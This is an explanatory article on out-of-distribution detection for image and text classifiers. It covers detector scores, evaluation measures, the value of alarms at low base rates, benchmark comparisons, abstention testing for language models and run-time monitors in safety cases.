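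The simplest score is the classifier's highest confidence, known as the maximum softmax probability. The system raises an alarm if max(*p*₁, …, *p*₄₀) is too low, where *p*ₖ is the confidence in sign *k*. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this score as a baseline in 2016. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still counts it among the most competitive methods. The test would probably miss the toad sign, because the recogniser's highest confidence for it was 0.88.

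The energy score uses the raw scores *s*ₖ that the network computes before softmax:

energy = −log(exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*₄₀))

The toad photograph scored 3 for "deer" and 1 for "general danger", so its energy is about −3.1. Suppose a dirty but genuine deer sign scores 13 and 11. The gap is the same, so its highest confidence is also 0.88, but its energy is −13.1. A threshold between the two energies separates the signs. This works only if unfamiliar pictures get low scores. *CORE* (2026) points out that no method that uses only the classifier's output can detect an OOD picture with confident scores.

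Distance methods go one layer back, to the learned features. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's list of features *h* with the average list μ for each class *c*:

distance = min over *c* of (*h* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, an input that differs from the nearest class average by 2 in only the first feature has a distance of 4/4 = 1, while one that differs by 2 in only the second has a distance of 4/0.25 = 16. A simpler alternative is the distance to the *k*-th nearest training example.

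One can also train several networks on the same data with different random seeds and measure how much they disagree. The networks must mostly agree on inputs like the training data, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. The model that recognises stop signs by their outline and the one that uses the lettering differ only once snow covers the letters. The usual measure is

disagreement = *H*(average of the networks' confidences) − average of *H*(each network's confidences)

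where *H* is entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two. If two networks both give 50% to "deer" and 50% to "general danger", the disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0, because both find the picture ambiguous in the same way. If one is certain of "deer" and the other of "general danger", it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The method fails when all the networks have learned the same shortcut.

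### Two measures of a detector

AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the medical studies, written here as a percentage. It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen OOD input as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one.

FPR@95 measures a detector at one threshold. The tester sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then counts the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. Lower is better, and a detector that guesses has an FPR@95 of 95%. (The letters stand for "false positive rate", which is confusing for anyone who thinks of an alarm as the positive result. In this convention the positives are the familiar inputs, and a false positive is an OOD input that got through.)

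A detector can have a high AUROC and still let many OOD inputs through. If the scores of familiar and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 90% corresponds to an FPR@95 of about 43%.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of these while flagging 5% of familiar inputs. Out of a million inputs, it catches 950 of the 1,000 OOD inputs and also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 familiar ones. Only 950 of its 50,900 alarms, or about 2%, are correct, so someone has to respond to about 54 alarms to find one OOD input. If 1 input in 10 were OOD, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

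AUROC and FPR@95 don't depend on how common OOD inputs are, so they don't show how that frequency affects a detector's results. The ImageNet version of a popular benchmark has 88,150 OOD images and 50,000 familiar ones, a mix that few systems will meet in use.

Raising the threshold doesn't help much unless the detector is very good. If the detector with an AUROC of 90% and bell-shaped scores flags only 1 familiar input in 1,000, it catches about 10% of OOD inputs, and still only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

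Whether a low share of correct alarms is acceptable depends on what the system does after an alarm. A false alarm that sends an X-ray to a second radiologist takes up a few minutes, but one that makes a car brake hard is dangerous, which is why Uber used a one-second delay. Some alarms on familiar inputs are also useful, because the classifier would have been wrong about those inputs.

### Which detectors do best

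*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) provides a common set of familiar and OOD pictures so that researchers can compare detectors on the same task. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, ran eleven detectors on its data in October. These are averages over eleven networks trained on ImageNet:

| Detector | Near: AUROC | Near: FPR@95 | Far: AUROC | Far: FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 77.2% | 73.2% | 85.2% | 53.6% |
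| Energy | 71.8% | 73.4% | 78.5% | 56.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 76.9% | 89.7% | 44.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9% | 64.0% | 92.3% | 34.4% |
| VarRatio | 82.0% | 60.4% | 93.8% | 29.5% |

Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to the same length before computing the Mahalanobis distance. VarRatio, Lee and Kang's own method, divides the distance to the nearest class by the variance of the distances to all classes. VarRatio did best in their tests, and researchers' tests tend to favour their own method, but Lee and Kang gave some rivals, including nearest neighbours, an advantage by tuning them on the test data. VarRatio still failed to flag 60% of the near OOD pictures.

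Networks trained on both pictures and captions are still worse at recognising unfamiliar pictures when these resemble the familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector built on CLIP that accepts as familiar 18% of pictures of textures but 61% of pictures from NINCO, a collection closer to the familiar data. When the familiar data is CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, the detector accepts 0.01% of handwritten digits and 60% of pictures from the similar collection CIFAR-10.

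The ranking of methods changes with the data and the network. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, Lee and Kang's method does slightly worse than the plain softmax score (76.5% against 78.1% AUROC). The energy score's average AUROC was 90.4% for one ImageNet network and 52.5% for another, barely better than guessing. This variation seems to conflict with *CORE*, which found that scores based on the classifier's output were the most consistent across network designs.

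How a network is trained affects how well detectors can recognise unfamiliar inputs, even when its design and data stay the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. No detector was best for every recipe. Average AUROC rose with the classifier's ordinary accuracy up to a point, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training pictures. Developers who choose the most accurate network may therefore get one that makes unfamiliar inputs slightly harder to detect.

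Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for a pattern behind these reversals. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13, an older convolutional network, and on a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. They also used CLIP to measure how far each OOD collection was from the training pictures, and sorted the collections into three groups instead of the usual near and far. The same photographs of house numbers were at a middling distance from one training collection and far from another.

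On VGG-13, energy and the largest raw score did best for near inputs, while methods that measure where an input lies relative to the classes did best as the distance grew. On the transformer, the best methods for middling and far inputs were mostly those that rebuild the features from their usual directions of variation and measure what is left over. The researchers link these results to how tightly each class's features cluster around their average. This clustering was very strong in VGG-13 but weak in the transformer.

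They could predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network from such measurements alone, with no OOD data. When they moved from VGG-13 to ResNet-18, another convolutional design, the best detector on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best available result than the strongest single detector did. This comparison favours the shortlists, because each held about 8 of the 22 detectors and only the one that turned out best was counted. Random shortlists of the same size did worse for ResNet-18 but about as well for 47 ImageNet networks. So for most networks in use, nobody can yet choose the right detector without trying several on realistic data.

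### Networks trained on one kind of image

A hospital's classifier may be trained only on tissue samples. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that such training removes the information the classifier would need to recognise an ImageNet picture of a dog, teapot or truck as unfamiliar.

They divide each input into class features, such as the shape of the cells, and domain features, which make a tissue image look like a tissue image. They assume that the two are independent, and that training minimises

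*I*(*x*; *z*) − β · *I*(*z*; *y*)

Here *x* is the input, *z* the network's internal representation, *y* the correct class, and *I* mutual information, the number of bits one quantity provides about another. The first term penalises keeping information, and the second rewards keeping information that helps to predict the class. Suppose *z* holds two bits about the domain features. Every training image comes from the same domain, so those bits don't help to distinguish the classes. Dropping them lowers the first term by two and leaves the second unchanged, so the best representation has no information about the domain features.

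The proof assumes perfect compression. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real training doesn't achieve this, and they extend the argument to partial compression. A more awkward gap is that the theorem doesn't constrain what a network does with inputs that never occur in training. Mutual information here is an average over the training distribution, which contains only tissue images. A representation can therefore contain no information about the domain on those images and still respond strangely to a handwritten digit.

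The experiments therefore carry most of the weight. The team used eleven collections, each of a single kind, including tissue samples, satellite images, food and playing cards. They held out a third of the classes in each, trained on the rest, and tested detectors on the held-out classes and on entirely different pictures. These are average FPR@95 values for a ResNet-50, leaving out a collection of rocks:

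| Detector | Held-out classes of the same kind | Other kinds of picture |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, general-purpose features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| General-purpose filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |

For a network trained on images of colon tissue, the softmax score accepted 53% of other kinds of picture on average, including 38% of handwritten digits and 96% of textures. (The paper's abstract gives 53% as the figure for digits alone, which doesn't match its tables.)

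The general-purpose features come from DINOv2, a network trained on a huge variety of images. When the researchers trained DINOv2 further on the single-domain collections, the share of other pictures that a nearest-neighbour detector let through rose from 0.9% to 25.4%. The network design and the detector were the same in both cases, so the further training evidently removed something the detector needed.

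It is less clear that training on a single domain is the cause. In Lee and Kang's tests, networks trained on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes range from fish to furniture, did even worse. The softmax score accepted 84% of the far pictures as familiar. These pictures showed digits, house numbers, textures and places, all of which Yang and colleagues also used. The comparison is loose because the CIFAR-100 networks started from random weights and learned only from tiny pictures. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on an equally small collection of mixed pictures would separate the effect of a narrow domain from the effect of further training in general.

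The remedy in the last row of the table works whichever explanation is right. An unmodified copy of DINOv2 first checks whether an input is the right kind of picture by measuring its distance to the 50th-nearest training image. The threshold is set so that 99% of the training images pass. A detector in the specialised network then looks for unknown classes among the remaining inputs. For the colon network, the method let through only 0.2% of chest X-rays, which a hospital could submit by mistake.

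The filter rejects about 1% of ordinary inputs, which matters a lot if OOD inputs are rarer than that. Outliers in the training data also weaken it. The rock collection, for example, contains a photograph of a marble countertop, and outliers like this loosened the threshold so much that half of the foreign pictures passed. The filter also doesn't help when an otherwise ordinary tissue image shows an unknown disease, and detectors still miss about 60% of these cases.

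### Unfamiliar, or only uncertain?

Li and colleagues think better scores won't solve the problem. A classifier's output measures its uncertainty about which class to choose, and its features measure what separates those classes. Neither was meant to show whether an input comes from the training distribution. The researchers trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it dogs. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so the features of dogs and cats overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

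A classifier can also be uncertain about in-distribution inputs. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure which one to name. Uncertainty scores separated these pictures from OOD ones with an AUROC of around 60%. On a class of striped textures, which no ImageNet class matches, the scores did about as well as chance.

To find out how much a better detector could improve results, researchers trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on a difficult OOD collection. A nonlinear classifier, or one that also used features from earlier layers, might do better, so their description of this gap as irreducible is too strong. More importantly, real detectors did much worse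 than the linear classifier, largely because they had no way to identify the relevant features.

The same difficulty appears even when each input is a single number. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values follow the same curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar values flags values far from zero in either direction and has an AUROC of 86%. A cruder rule that flags only large positive values reaches 92%. If the OOD values are centred on −2 instead, the perfect model's AUROC stays at 86%, but the cruder rule's falls to 8%. The best detector therefore depends on where the OOD inputs lie, which can't be determined from familiar data.

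Li and colleagues tested several popular ways to improve OOD detection. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble reflects uncertainty about the right weights, which shrinks as familiar data accumulates, whether or not OOD inputs exist. In their approximation of such an ensemble, detection got worse with more training data. Adding a class for "anything else" helped only with inputs similar to the examples in that class. When they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" class, it recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

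Another repair, outlier exposure, trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of OOD pictures. This improved detection on most benchmarks but lowered accuracy on altered pictures of familiar classes by more than 10 points. A road-sign recogniser trained this way might flag a snow-covered stop sign that it could otherwise have read. Li and colleagues conclude that developers must decide whether a system should cope with a change or report it.

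Their criticism is convincing if the aim is to find inputs from another distribution. But a safety engineer may care more about whether the answer is wrong, and measuring uncertainty is sensible for that purpose. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that, for both kinds of network, simple confidence-based scores were best at detecting a classifier's ordinary mistakes on familiar pictures.

### When a language model declines to answer

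The confusion between "unfamiliar" and "wrong" also affects tests on text. Li and colleagues gave sentence pairs from SNLI to BART, a language model trained on a similar collection, MultiNLI, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Uncertainty scores had an FPR@95 above 95%, no better than guessing. But SNLI uses the same three answers as MultiNLI, so BART may have judged many of the new pairs correctly, and flagging those would not have been useful.

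A chat model can decline to answer, so testers can score its responses instead of a number computed inside the model. Scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing, so they need to count at least right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 70 right, while another answers 75 and gets 65 right. The first has higher accuracy, but it gave 30 wrong answers and the second gave 10.

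The second model may just have a stricter threshold for answering, without being any better at recognising which answers are likely to be wrong. To find out, a tester can rank the first model's answers by confidence and discard the 25 least confident. If 10 of the remaining 75 are wrong, the two models are equally good at recognising likely errors and differ only in their thresholds. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's main measures extend this comparison to every possible number of discarded answers, so the result doesn't depend on a single threshold.

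A test of abstention also needs questions that nobody could answer, such as who won "last year's" championship when the year is missing. It needs easy questions too, because a model that declines everything makes no errors. Such a test measures whether a model declines when it should, which is different from recognising unfamiliar input, since every word in the championship question is ordinary.

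### Monitoring in use

The makers of a safety-critical system write a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A detector for unfamiliar inputs is one part of that argument. In the process Hodge and colleagues describe, engineers identify how each trained component, such as a pedestrian detector, could contribute to an accident and derive requirements for it. Independent testers then check those requirements before release.

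All of this evidence holds only inside the operational design domain, so the system also needs a run-time monitor, such as an OOD detector, to check during operation whether the assumptions in the safety case are still true. The makers also have to decide in advance what an alarm triggers, how to judge its seriousness and how to correct the underlying problem. A monitor's usefulness depends on how well whatever takes over from the model responds, and in Austin the remote assistant gave Waymo's car the wrong answer.

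The draft robustness standard from ISO (2025) also requires the operator to regularly collect data that represents current use and test the network on it against the original limits, more often where the risk is higher. These tests are too slow to stop a car in front of a fire, but if they use up-to-date answers, they can catch changes that a detector misses, such as a new meaning for an existing sign.

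### Testing on novelty that someone chose

Developers have to test a detector on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs to show that it works, but they can only use kinds that somebody has thought of and collected. Many also use such inputs to tune the detector. As a precaution, they usually tune it on one half of an OOD dataset and test it on the other half. Lee and Kang compared this with a stricter test, in which they tuned the detector on all but one of their OOD datasets and tested it on the one left out.

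| Linear detector fitted on a network's features | Usual test: AUROC / FPR@95 | Stricter test: AUROC / FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet networks | 98.9% / 5.0% | 91.7% / 35.3% |
| CIFAR-100 networks | 94.5% / 26.2% | 74.7% / 79.8% |

On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than VarRatio on a new kind of input. VarRatio uses no OOD data and had an AUROC of 80.8%. Fitting had trained the detector to recognise particular datasets rather than unfamiliar inputs in general. Tuning a single constant on OpenOOD's validation dataset did not cause this problem.

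The researchers explain the drop with some geometry. Draw an arrow from the average familiar input to the average input of an OOD collection, and let *L* be its length, measured relative to the spread of the data. The best linear detector for that collection looks along this arrow and separates the two groups by *L*. A detector fitted on other collections looks along their average arrow, at an angle θ to the first, and separates them by only *L* · cos θ. The loss is therefore

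*L* · (1 − cos θ)

With *L* = 3, the AUROC falls from 98% to 97% when the cosine is 0.9, and to 80% when it is 0.4. The cosine averaged 0.91 for detectors that use only an input's general distance from the classes, and 0.42 for those that can also use which class it is near. Over 274 combinations of features and networks, the formula ranked the measured losses almost perfectly.

A collection of 10,000 OOD pictures is therefore closer to one example of novelty than to 10,000, just as many video frames of one stop sign are close to a single example. OpenOOD has five OOD collections for ImageNet. Researchers chose them, so they aren't a random sample of all the kinds of novelty a system might meet. Even if they were, Hoeffding's inequality would give the average AUROC a margin of error of about 61 percentage points. Lee and Kang found that the loss shrank as they fitted the detector on more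 collections, and it was still shrinking when they had no more to add.
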